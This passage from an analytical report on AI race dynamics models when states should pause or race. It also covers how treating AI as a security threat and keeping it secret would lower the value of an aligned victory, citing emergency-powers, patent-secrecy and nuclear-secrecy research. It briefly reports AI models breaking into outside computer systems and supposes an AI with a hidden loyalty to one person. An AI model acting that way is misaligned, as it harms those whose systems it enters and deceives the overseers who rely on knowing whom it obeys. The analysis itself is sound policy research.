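The size of the effect depends on how likely a racing winner is to cause a catastrophe. If that chance were only 5 percent, with the same chances of winning, the threshold would be 6.5 at *q* = 1 and 4.6 at *q* = 0.9. Catastrophes would be so rare that each would have to be 1.9 worse to match the loss from ordinary victories. People who worry less about misalignment therefore have more reason to ask what an aligned victory would be worth.

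The loss caused by racing matters most. If a winner that paused would govern just as badly as one that raced, the threshold only falls from 1.5 to 1.2 when *q* drops to 0.8. But if racing makes the winner govern worse, even modest losses are large enough to change the calculation. For China, niplav gives 0.80 for a raced victory and 0.85 for an unopposed one, which puts the threshold at about 0.99 if the unopposed figure stands in for a victory after pausing. For the United States, niplav's 0.95 for a raced victory and a value between 0.95 and 1 for an unhurried one put the threshold between 1.2 and 1.4.

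A worse prize does less to stop a race that has already started. If the rival is racing, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, so the state keeps racing unless *C* exceeds 7.5 at *q* = 1, 6.1 at *q* = 0.9 or 4.7 at *q* = 0.8. When *C* is between the thresholds for a pausing and a racing rival, each state prefers to do whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. This range runs from 1.5 to 7.5 at *q* = 1 and from about 0.4 to 4.7 at *q* = 0.8. A worse prize therefore makes an agreement to pause stable at much lower values of *C*, but states would still need a way to reach that agreement.

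All of this assumes that a rival's safe victory is worth nothing. With *q* = 1, the threshold against a pausing rival falls to zero once *W* drops to 0.4, and on niplav's figures *W* would be about 0.16. Someone who judges outcomes by their value to humanity, as niplav does, should therefore pause if the rival does, whatever the institutional loss. Racing came out ahead in niplav's own comparison partly because niplav never expected China to pause.

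The result differs from Tan's, in which a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage anyone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can make the world safer by pausing, because a rival that has also paused will win safely. In Tan's endgame, if one player waits, the other deploys an AI that is just as dangerous.

### Three barriers between a racing state and its prize

Katzke and Futerman take a much less favorable view of victory. In their account, war, loss of control and concentration of power at home are successive barriers, and a state must overcome all three before it can be said to have won.

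War is the earliest danger, because a rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack before the project is finished. That risk would be low if the rival didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader could try to hide its progress, which is hard when the project uses so much energy and so many chips. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can still win, in which case the race is too close to leave the leader spare time for safety. The rival will also keep up if it can steal the research, and may resort to force if it can't.

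A state that avoids war still has to control the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control. If those methods work, concentration of power is the remaining barrier, and a secret, hurried project gives the public no say in how the AI may be used.

The paper gives no probabilities for the barriers, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 percent of races end in war, 15 percent of the rest end in loss of control, and 30 percent of the remaining victories lead to a permanent concentration of power. The chance of clearing every barrier is then 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 54 percent. Out of 100 races, about 10 fail through war, 13 or 14 through loss of control and 23 through concentration of power. Concentration of power causes the most failures even though almost a quarter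 of the races fail before reaching that barrier.

Treating each barrier as pass or fail exaggerates the loss if some power grabs are fairly mild. If a power grab destroyed half the value on average, *q* would be 0.85 and the race would be worth 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.65. The same race would be worth 0.765 in a model that gives every safe victory the full prize.

The barriers also tend to be highest when the prize is largest, because all of them follow from the assumption of a decisive advantage. In a simple example, there is an even chance that superintelligence brings such an advantage. If it does, the prize is 1 and the state has a 40 percent chance of clearing the barriers. If it doesn't, the prize is 0.2 and the chance is 90 percent. The race is then worth 0.29, whereas multiplying the average prize by the average chance would give 0.39.

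Katzke and Futerman include the dangers in their payoffs. In their illustrative game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1, while neither side gets more than 2 if only one races. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses different payoffs to represent the view of people who favour racing. Each side gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of the payoffs affects whether a state races. With this second set, a state will race whatever its rival does, whereas a state that values winning alone less than mutual restraint will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same.

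Rendall and colleagues also name three dangers of a race, but theirs are being overtaken by a rival, war and loss of control. They leave domestic concentration of power off the list, though they write in one sentence that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators". They also expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. A year earlier, two of the three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had given the subject more room, listing catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI as one of five separate risks. Leaving this danger off the later list makes the case against racing simpler and perhaps easier to accept, because the argument doesn't require a government to admit that it might abuse its own victory. But it also makes an aligned victory look better than the three authors probably believe it would be.

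### Whether states care how good the outcome is

Modellers have a good reply to the complaint that they ignore *q*. They are trying to predict what states will do, and states may care far more about their power relative to rivals than about the quality of the distant future. Roussel and colleagues define a state's self-interest mainly as survival, prosperity or position in the international system. On this view, a state that wins has secured its position, so 1 is the right value for its payoff.

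Katzke and Futerman give an invented example of such reasoning. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. The United States considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it builds. It can make this decision without considering how good an American victory would be.

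The answer changes if the state also counts the collapse of its own political system as a worst case. The two risks become equal if one in nine controlled American victories ends that way, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 is about 0.20. A government that wanted to preserve the constitution as well as the country's borders would count such a collapse as a worst case, even if it had no concern for humanity or the distant future.

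Whether a government would count such a collapse depends on who makes the decision. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational actors, although a ruling party also tries to keep executive power and may neglect the nation's long-term interests. A leader who expected to benefit from a power grab might value a raced victory at 1.1. In the illustrative race against a pausing rival, that would raise the threshold for *C* from 1.5 to about 2.1. Concentration of power would then make the leader more eager to race even as it lowered *q* for the public.

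If the modellers are right about motives, their predictions still hold, and warnings about the quality of victory won't persuade governments to slow down. Supporters of a pause would have to convince leaders that a catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough, or reduce what the loser would lose, which lowers *W*. They could also try to give more influence to people who would suffer under a bad victory, such as legislators and voters.

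The payoffs would then measure what victory does for the winning state's position, or for its leaders, and we could learn very little from them about what it is worth to anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that it is morally right. They point out that the moral claim requires the nation's victory to be much better for the world, which a model that sets the value of victory at 1 cannot establish.

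The defence also doesn't cover models that judge whether a race is good for society. Tan compares the race with what a benevolent planner would choose to maximise both players' welfare, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use their model to ask which policies improve welfare. A benevolent planner should care what the winner does with an aligned AI, even if the racing states do not. In Tan's model, the risk of catastrophe already makes the planner wait longer than the competitors. If haste also made an aligned victory less valuable, the planner would have a further reason to wait.

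## How treating AI as a security threat changes who decides

Models of AI races usually treat each state as a single player choosing how fast to go. In a real government, many people have a say, and a race tends to reduce their number. If the smaller group makes worse decisions than the larger one would have, *q* falls even though the AI does exactly what its controllers intend.

### From a speech to an emergency

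The usual route is securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the classic account of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. In their view, a danger becomes a security issue when people successfully present it as one, not simply because it is large. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example that traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism, but only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

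The process starts when a speaker with some authority, such as a president or a defence minister, declares that something with a claim to survival is in mortal danger. Buzan and his co-authors call the threatened thing the *referent object*. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a species or all of humanity. The declaration is only a *securitizing move*, which succeeds if a relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the proposed response. The speaker can then take measures that ordinary rules would forbid, such as ruling by decree or detaining people without trial.

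A government can treat AI as dangerous, and control it strictly, without treating it as an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some of the government texts name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. Others describe risks to manage through monitoring and regulation, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly did. The study counted themes, so it cannot show whether the texts persuaded any audience.

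### Who drops out of the decision

The choice of referent object, the thing to be protected, determines whose interests count. If it is the United States, the Chinese public is treated as part of the threat, and allies matter only as far as they help. The roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States then have no one among the decision-makers to ask what the future will be worth to them.

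In the Copenhagen account, the audience can be a small group of fellow members of the political, military or economic elite, so a president may only need to convince a few generals, company heads and committee chairs. Voters might not hear about the decision until it is hard to reverse.

The exceptional measures then exclude the people whose job is to object. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, an essay on AI policy from early 2025, Leicht describes how this would work. A government can dismiss outside experts by saying they know nothing about the real, secret capabilities. It can also take the balance between risks and benefits out of public debate by declaring it a matter of national security. Anyone who wants to join the debate needs access to sensitive work, and the government decides who gets it.

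These people affect *q* because they catch different mistakes. A legislature can refuse to pay for a bad plan and a court can stop an illegal one. Allies will object to terms that leave them powerless, and critics may notice something valuable that the planners forgot. A project that controls superintelligence has to decide who may give the superintelligence orders, how to share the wealth it creates and which values it should follow, so an uncorrected mistake could be very large.

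Fewer participants also means fewer vetoes, which can let a good decision through when it would otherwise be blocked. Constitutions provide for emergency powers for that reason. Some critics of the Copenhagen School argue that climate change is so dire that governments *should* securitize it, to mobilise the necessary resources. Securitization therefore lowers *q* only if the objections it silences would have done more good than harm. That seems likely for decisions about how to use a decisive advantage, which are hard to undo and affect everybody, but less clear for decisions about guarding a data centre.

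### Splitting the loss in two

The expected loss depends on two quantities. Let *z* be the probability that a government securitizes the winning project, and *h* the amount by which *q* falls if it does, compared with the same project under ordinary politics. Then

**expected loss from securitization = *z* × *h***

With invented values of *z* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.05, which equals the entire institutional loss niplav assigned to an American victory. Most of that expected loss would count as caused by the race, because a government without a rival has much less reason to declare an emergency.

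Securitization comes in degrees. Leicht describes a spectrum with the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers at one end, energy production in the middle, and microelectronics, computers and the internet at the other end. AI moves toward the Manhattan Project end whenever control over the technology, or over decisions about developing and spreading it, passes from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. Estimating the expected loss therefore requires a probability and a loss for each region of the spectrum. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of something like the Manhattan Project, with a loss of 0.15, a 40 percent chance of something like the energy industry, with a loss of 0.05, and a 30 percent chance that AI stays as civilian as the internet, with no loss. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.065.

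### How likely is it?

Some prominent writers treat securitization as almost certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that great powers will threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising AI.

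Leicht thinks this confidence is misplaced. Companies already have strong reasons to improve AI, because they can sell each improvement, and private investors fund the work. The atomic bomb might never have been built without government money, but AI is being developed without it. Militaries also need far more reliability than offices do, so Leicht expected AI to affect the economy sooner than the battlefield. A takeover would cost a great deal and would offend the technology investors in Trump's own coalition, who want the government to stay out. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks.

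Leicht also suspects that the predictions are partly self-fulfilling, and that many of the people making them would gain if they came true. Established AI developers with close government ties would be hard for newcomers to displace, and defence contractors could win contracts. Safety advocates may find that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product will accept rules for a strategic weapon. Other people then adapt their own proposals to the policy they expect, money and attention shift towards it, and the debate moves from whether to securitize AI to how. If these forecasts raised *z* from 0.3 to 0.5, and *h* were 0.1, they would cause a loss of 0.02 of the reference future.

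Having a motive for making a prediction doesn't make it false, and events since then give only mixed support to the idea that this one is self-fulfilling. More than two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, the president responded to a security scare by letting the AI companies police themselves. On September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

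According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump said at the event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. In the Copenhagen School's terms, this is close to a securitizing move, with China as the rival, but the government has not followed it with exceptional measures such as taking over a laboratory or suspending a law. If anything, it has used the race as a reason to leave the companies alone.

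The dispute over nationalization is therefore still mostly about the future. The more immediate disagreement in Washington is over whether voluntary promises are enough. The accord says that turning the promises into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The board could become an ordinary regulator, a ceremonial committee or the beginning of a government project.

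None of this determines *z*, which concerns the project that wins, not AI policy in an average year. Leicht's barriers are strongest while AI is mainly a commercial product. A project about to give its owner a decisive advantage has enormous military value by definition, and the difficulties of taking it over would seem small compared with that advantage. Leicht accepts that an external shock could overcome the barriers, and that government intervention becomes nearly necessary at some level of capability. But AI might improve so quickly that a company finishes before the government organises a response. For an American victory, any value of *z* between 0.4 and 0.8 seems defensible, though that range is this report's judgement and isn't based on data.

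The accord also matters for *h* because it shows that legislatures and the public can be left out even without an emergency. Six companies and a president agreed on it, and Congress did not vote. The unsecuritized project used as the comparison may therefore not be very democratic either. Any value that project loses as a result is part of the institutional loss, but securitization didn't cause it.

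### Protecting the nation or protecting everyone

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that threaten all of humanity. His dissertation abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts two ways of presenting such a danger. When humanity is presented as what needs protecting, the danger itself is the enemy and states have a reason to restrain themselves together, but when the nation is, the enemy is usually another nation. Sears found that states take extraordinary action to protect humanity when the great powers agree on the first framing, and fail to do so when they fear a rival more than the shared danger.

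The abstract names three case studies. From 1942 to 1946, governments and scientists considered putting atomic energy under international control. The effort collapsed, partly because the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States kept its own. Between 1968 and 1972, states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons. The treaty was a success, although the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The third case, AI since 2014, is unfinished.

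Sears proposed that three conditions influence which framing prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups leaders listen to, and what leaders believe about the threat. At least the third now favours the national framing in the United States, if Trump means what he says about winners and losers.

Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, used this work in 2024 to criticize Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. By Futerman's count, the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times. It uses the word "existential" 7 times, 3 of them about a race with China and only 1 clearly about AGI's danger to humanity. Futerman mainly objects that Aschenbrenner claims to describe a world in which states fight over superintelligence but helps to create it. Once leaders believe that national survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is racing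 against them, and a pause or a joint international project becomes almost impossible to propose.

According to Futerman, Sears looked at ten attempts, four of which at least partly succeeded: those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. This does not establish a 40 percent success rate, because four of the ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are hardly independent, and AI is itself on the list. Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to unite the world against nuclear weapons or climate change has worked, and they find the existing explanations for these failures unconvincing.

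Sears's outcome is also only indirectly relevant to *q*. He asked whether states neutralised a threat to survival, which has more to do with war and the misalignment loss, *p*, than with the quality of life after an aligned victory. It bears on *q* because national framing rules out the international project used as the reference future. Ruling that project out is a real loss only if it was achievable. Futerman admits that the national framing is probably easier to promote, because governments have long seen AI as a source of national power.

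Presenting AI as a threat to all humanity would not automatically protect legislatures and critics either. A world body with emergency powers to stop AI development could override national parliaments and courts, and Futerman does not settle how many ordinary policy options this framing would rule out. The framing might still be the better choice, mainly because it could lower *p*.

### What emergencies do to democracies

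Research on states of emergency, which let a government temporarily set aside some constitutional limits, comes closest to measuring *h*. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) compared periods with and without a state of emergency in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), which presented an earlier edition of their study. They measured democracy using data from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which gathers the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After accounting for economic development, inequality and other factors, they estimated the increase at 59 percent.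 A year later their estimate was 75 percent, so it depends a good deal on how they set up the analysis.

In the earlier edition, 86 percent of the democratic declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. This is weaker evidence against emergencies than it appears, because serious declines usually end badly anyway. Of 96 declines that began between 1900 and 2019, only 19 stopped short of breakdown. Emergencies may make a decline more likely to start without much affecting how it ends.

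The effect of a 75 percent increase also depends on the starting rate. Fifty-four declines in sixty democracies over 43 years come to about 2 percent per country per year. This figure is rough because it mixes numbers from the two editions and not every country was a democracy throughout. An emergency would raise the rate to 3.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one decline would rise from 18 to 30 percent, or about 12 percentage points. If a decline destroyed half the value of an aligned victory, *h* would be about 0.06. Only the 75 percent in this calculation is a research finding. The ten years and the loss of half the value are illustrative.

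The finding is also a correlation, and leaders who want more power may be the ones who declare emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This time is different?* found that during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, whether a government declared an emergency depended mainly on how much discretionary power it would gain, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Some of the 75 percent may therefore reflect leaders who would have weakened democracy even without an emergency.

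The pandemic is also a reason for caution about the size of the effect. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that the pandemic seems not to have caused further democratic decline in 2020 and had only a limited effect in 2021, although governments around the world took exceptional measures and many scholars expected a wave of decline. It did worsen problems that some democracies already had. The effect may depend on the cause of the emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a study of established democracies from 1973 to 2018, found that democracy declined after emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not after natural disasters. Governments were less likely to abuse emergency powers where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

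### Why these rates transfer poorly to AI

A race to superintelligence doesn't fit either of Peltz's categories. The threat is man-made, but most of it would come from abroad, and it could last for years with no event to mark its end. American courts and opposition parties are stronger than in many countries in the data, which points to a smaller *h*. In 2019, Lührmann and Rooney described American democracy as much more robust than Turkey's, but warned that Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border carried real risks.

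A government might take control of AI without ever formally declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a stream of presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi that together amounted to undeclared rule by executive decree. An American president could classify research and direct the laboratories through contracts while the courts stayed open, and a researcher who looked only for declared emergencies would miss it.

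AI could also remove the ways countries have recovered from past declines. A ruler who abuses an emergency normally needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, some of whom can refuse to cooperate. If aligned AI did their work, a decline that used to last twenty years might never end. Historical rates would then underestimate *h*, perhaps badly. Leicht calls securitization irreversible even if AI doesn't replace these people, because companies protect their contracts and the Pentagon protects its budget.

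These considerations push in opposite directions, and data from 1974 to 2016 cannot show which is stronger. The figure of 0.06 is best read as an estimate for a world in which AI changes politics very little. In a world where the winner has a decisive advantage, abuse might be about as likely but would do more damage. If a decline destroyed 90 percent of the value instead of half, the same 12 percentage points would give an *h* of about 0.11.

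### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner doesn't deny that a government project would be drastic, but he argues that the alternatives are worse, for three connected reasons. First, private laboratories cannot defend themselves against a determined foreign intelligence service, so China would steal the key research or the trained models. Second, good security would preserve a lead of perhaps a year or two, part of which the United States could use to make the AI safe. Third, somebody has to command a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons, and he would rather it be an elected government, with a constitution and more than two centuries of checks and balances, than the head of a start-up.

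Security and a longer lead are supposed to lower *p*, and the formula shows how far *q* could fall before it cancelled that benefit. The table uses niplav's *q* of 0.95 for a victory under private companies and assumes that government control lowers *p*. The first two rows start from niplav's *p* of 10 percent for a racing United States, and the last starts from niplav's much gloomier personal estimate of about 60 percent. All the other values of *p* are invented.

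| *p* under companies | *p* under government | Lowest *q* worth accepting | Largest *h* worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

With an *h* of 0.06, government control is not worthwhile in the first two rows, even though it halves the risk of catastrophe in the second. It is clearly worthwhile in the last two. Someone who thinks misalignment is likely can reasonably accept a good deal of damage to democracy to reduce that risk, but someone who thinks it is unlikely should hesitate.

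This assumes that *p* falls, which depends on whether the government uses its lead for safety. Futerman doubts that it would, because the same belief in a race that justifies the project also makes it hard to slow down. During the Cold War, for example, Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Suppose using the lead for safety would cut *p* from 0.10 to 0.05, but there is only a 40 percent chance that the government will do this. On average, *p* then falls only to 0.08, and the largest *h* worth accepting drops from 0.05 to about 0.02.

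Treating AI as a security threat could also shrink the American lead. Leicht points out that China has been catching up in many technologies that the American military controls, while the United States still led in AI, which the military did not control. Government control might reduce competition between the laboratories and drive away the investors who pay for their computers. Moving the competition from the market to the military could make both countries hurry, which would raise *p*. But a stolen model could wipe out a lead overnight, and Leicht says little about that danger. How much weight it deserves depends on how close China already is to stealing the models, which outsiders can't easily know.

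Aschenbrenner's point about the chain of command concerns *q* instead, so a low *p* does not weaken this part of the case. If a company would use its victory badly, securitization could make the future *better*. Suppose a victory controlled by a chief executive is worth 0.80 and one controlled by a government under emergency rules is worth 0.88. Then *h* is −0.08, and government control is worthwhile even if *p* stays the same. But the government's claim to do better rests on its courts, legislature and elections, which an emergency weakens. Peltz's results suggest that the claim is strongest for a project that involves judges and the opposition from the beginning. A government that involved them would give up much of the speed and freedom of action it wanted from the emergency.

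Better security doesn't require emergency rule. Futerman argues that governments could require stronger cyber-security and restrict the spread of trained models through ordinary politics. If so, a country could get much of the reduction in *p* that Aschenbrenner promises and keep its *q*. Aschenbrenner would answer that no private company can reach the necessary standard, and the companies' recent conduct lends him some support. On the day of the accord, as Basu recounts, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a good reason to distrust self-policing, but Congress has not yet tried binding rules with real penalties, and it could do so without declaring an emergency.

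## What secrecy costs the winner

AI companies keep secrets without any declared emergency, and a project close to superintelligence would probably keep more. What that does to *q* depends on what the project hides and from whom. At least three different practices count as secrecy:

- *Weight secrecy* protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and the methods for training it. It is aimed at thieves.
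- *Capability secrecy* conceals from rivals how good the best models are.
- *Plan secrecy* keeps the public and its representatives from learning what the winner intends to do with its AI, which goals the system has and whose orders it follows.

A classified project would probably adopt all three at once, since the same clearances and non-disclosure agreements work for each. But their benefits and drawbacks are quite different.

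| Secrecy about | Main benefit | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and methods | Thieves cannot copy the model, and its developer can still withdraw or repair it | Outsiders find fewer faults and build less on the work |
| Capabilities | A rival may not realise that it should hurry or attack | Rivals may assume the worst, and cannot check an agreement to slow down |
| Plans and goals | Leaders avoid delay and early opposition | Fewer people can object, and outsiders cannot check whom the system obeys |

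### How secrecy lowers the value of a victory

Secrecy makes mistakes last longer. Suppose a project gives its AI a rule for dividing new wealth that accidentally leaves out everyone without a bank account. The AI is aligned and follows the rule exactly. An outside economist might spot the gap within a week if the rule were public, but the few dozen insiders who wrote it together could miss it for years.

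Secrecy also limits who can object to a risk that everyone bears. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes how Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Hardly anyone outside the project knew of the danger, so the rest of humanity had no say.

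Nuclear power is a better precedent. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had also worked on the bomb, thought that technical experts should calculate a risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Anyone could dispute that number, even though bomb designs stayed secret. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) complain that AI companies now set such limits themselves and use a race with China as the excuse. Their complaint applies even to companies that publish their limits, so openness alone would not resolve it.

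A slower spread of benefits matters mostly to people alive now. If secrecy kept a new medicine off the market for four years, someone with forty years left to live would lose a tenth of the time in which it could have helped, and some patients would die before it was released.

Uncertainty about whom the system obeys is probably more dangerous. Outsiders who can't examine an AI or its training have to trust the project's account of whom it obeys, and the AI could have a hidden loyalty to one person. Even an honest winner would have no way to reassure its own citizens or its allies.

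### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best measurements of how secrecy slows the spread of benefits come from patents. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted it. Inventors could not appeal, and disclosure eventually became punishable by two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent filings during the war, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled almost all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

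Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 8,475 of the secret applications, excluding the Manhattan Project, and found that 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead used the mass cancellation, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was released within months. He measured how the gap between secret and ordinary patents in the same field changed with the filing year.

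Among inventors without government research contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than one from 1940. The difference appears in inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then fades. Gross reads this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions, though the ideas themselves came back into use.

Secrecy orders also drove firms away from the affected fields. A firm that had patented in a field before the war was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there again in 1946–50 if all its wartime applications in that field had received orders than if hardly any had. The effect was still 25 points in 1956–60. For small firms, it was 67 points in 1946–50. Some of them may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts it because he would expect large firms to make that switch more readily.

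He also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10 percent of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in them. Almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Secrecy did keep information from spreading, however, since technical words from secret patents became more common in books and in other patents only from 1945, as the orders ended.

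Most of the damage to later invention was temporary, which is encouraging for *q*. Patents from government contractors showed no detectable loss of follow-on invention, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret work with trusted suppliers. The harm therefore seems to depend a good deal on how long secrecy lasts and who has access to the secret work.

Gross could not establish how much the whole economy lost. The most secretive fields were growing quickly both before and after the war, and he had no clean comparison for them. Citations also don't measure how much an invention improved people's lives. The secrecy orders covered inventions, not government decisions, so the study does not estimate the losses from keeping government plans secret.

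### Nuclear secrecy after the war

Secrecy about ordinary military inventions ended within months of the fighting. By the end of 1945, fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, about 7 percent of the total, and most of them covered nuclear energy, the technology that seemed to offer a decisive advantage.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data for information on making or using atomic weapons and on producing nuclear fuel and power. According to a Physics World review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the wording could make nuclear weapons information "born secret", whoever discovered it. The secrecy continued after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and ended the four-year American monopoly. In 1979 the government tried to suppress an account of the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance or access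 to restricted data, but it eventually dropped the case (Physics Today, *the conundrums of atomic secrecy*). According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government most recently classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001. D'Agostino (2021) describes Restricted Data as a legal category that still applies.

Patent secrecy also outlasted the war, in a milder form. Congress passed a peacetime version in 1951, with yearly reviews and a right of appeal. Gross notes that between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications.

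A government that believed AI gave it a decisive advantage would be more likely to treat it like the atomic bomb, and keep it secret, than like synthetic rubber. If that secrecy lasted for generations and covered plans as well as designs, a temporary loss could turn into lock-in.

But the history doesn't show that keeping nuclear secrets for so long was a mistake. Bomb designs are still dangerous, and hiding them may have stopped somebody from building a bomb. American democracy has also survived eighty years of nuclear secrecy, which suggests that a country can hide a weapon's design without intolerable harm to its courts, elections and newspapers. That is less reassuring about an AI that helps run the government, because hiding the AI's goals would mean hiding how the country is governed.

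### When rivals should know

Capability secrecy affects *p* more than *q*, and models of races disagree about whether it raises or lowers *p*. Emery and colleagues argue that openness is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model largely because the model assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They made winning depend partly on luck and varied how much a small lead improves the odds.

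Two teams that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, but teams that learn they are close may sacrifice safety to get ahead. If small leads decide the race, this second effect is larger and openness about capabilities raises the risk, so anyone who thinks a lead of a few weeks would settle the race has a reason to hide them. If luck matters more, openness usually lowers the risk, so someone who expects unpredictable breakthroughs has a reason to reveal capabilities. Not knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous, and Emery and colleagues attribute American haste over the bomb partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress.

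Agreements to slow down provide a stronger argument for openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that could agree to *pace*, which means developing AI only at the speed of safety research, *g*, where full speed is 1. Each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay *L*. A firm that cheats can therefore run at full speed for *L* before its rival notices, and gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If safety research moves at half of full speed and models stay hidden for a year, the cheating firm gains a lead of six months of full-speed progress.

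That lead doesn't always wreck the agreement. When disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race however open they are, and when it is likely enough, they can keep pacing however long the delay. Between these extremes, the agreement can survive a delay only up to a certain length. A new calculation uses the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples and assumes a constant rate of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety. It puts the intermediate range between disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. Within that range, firms that are more afraid of disaster can tolerate more secrecy from each other, and the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

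Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company and track models it has not yet deployed. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as a candidate.

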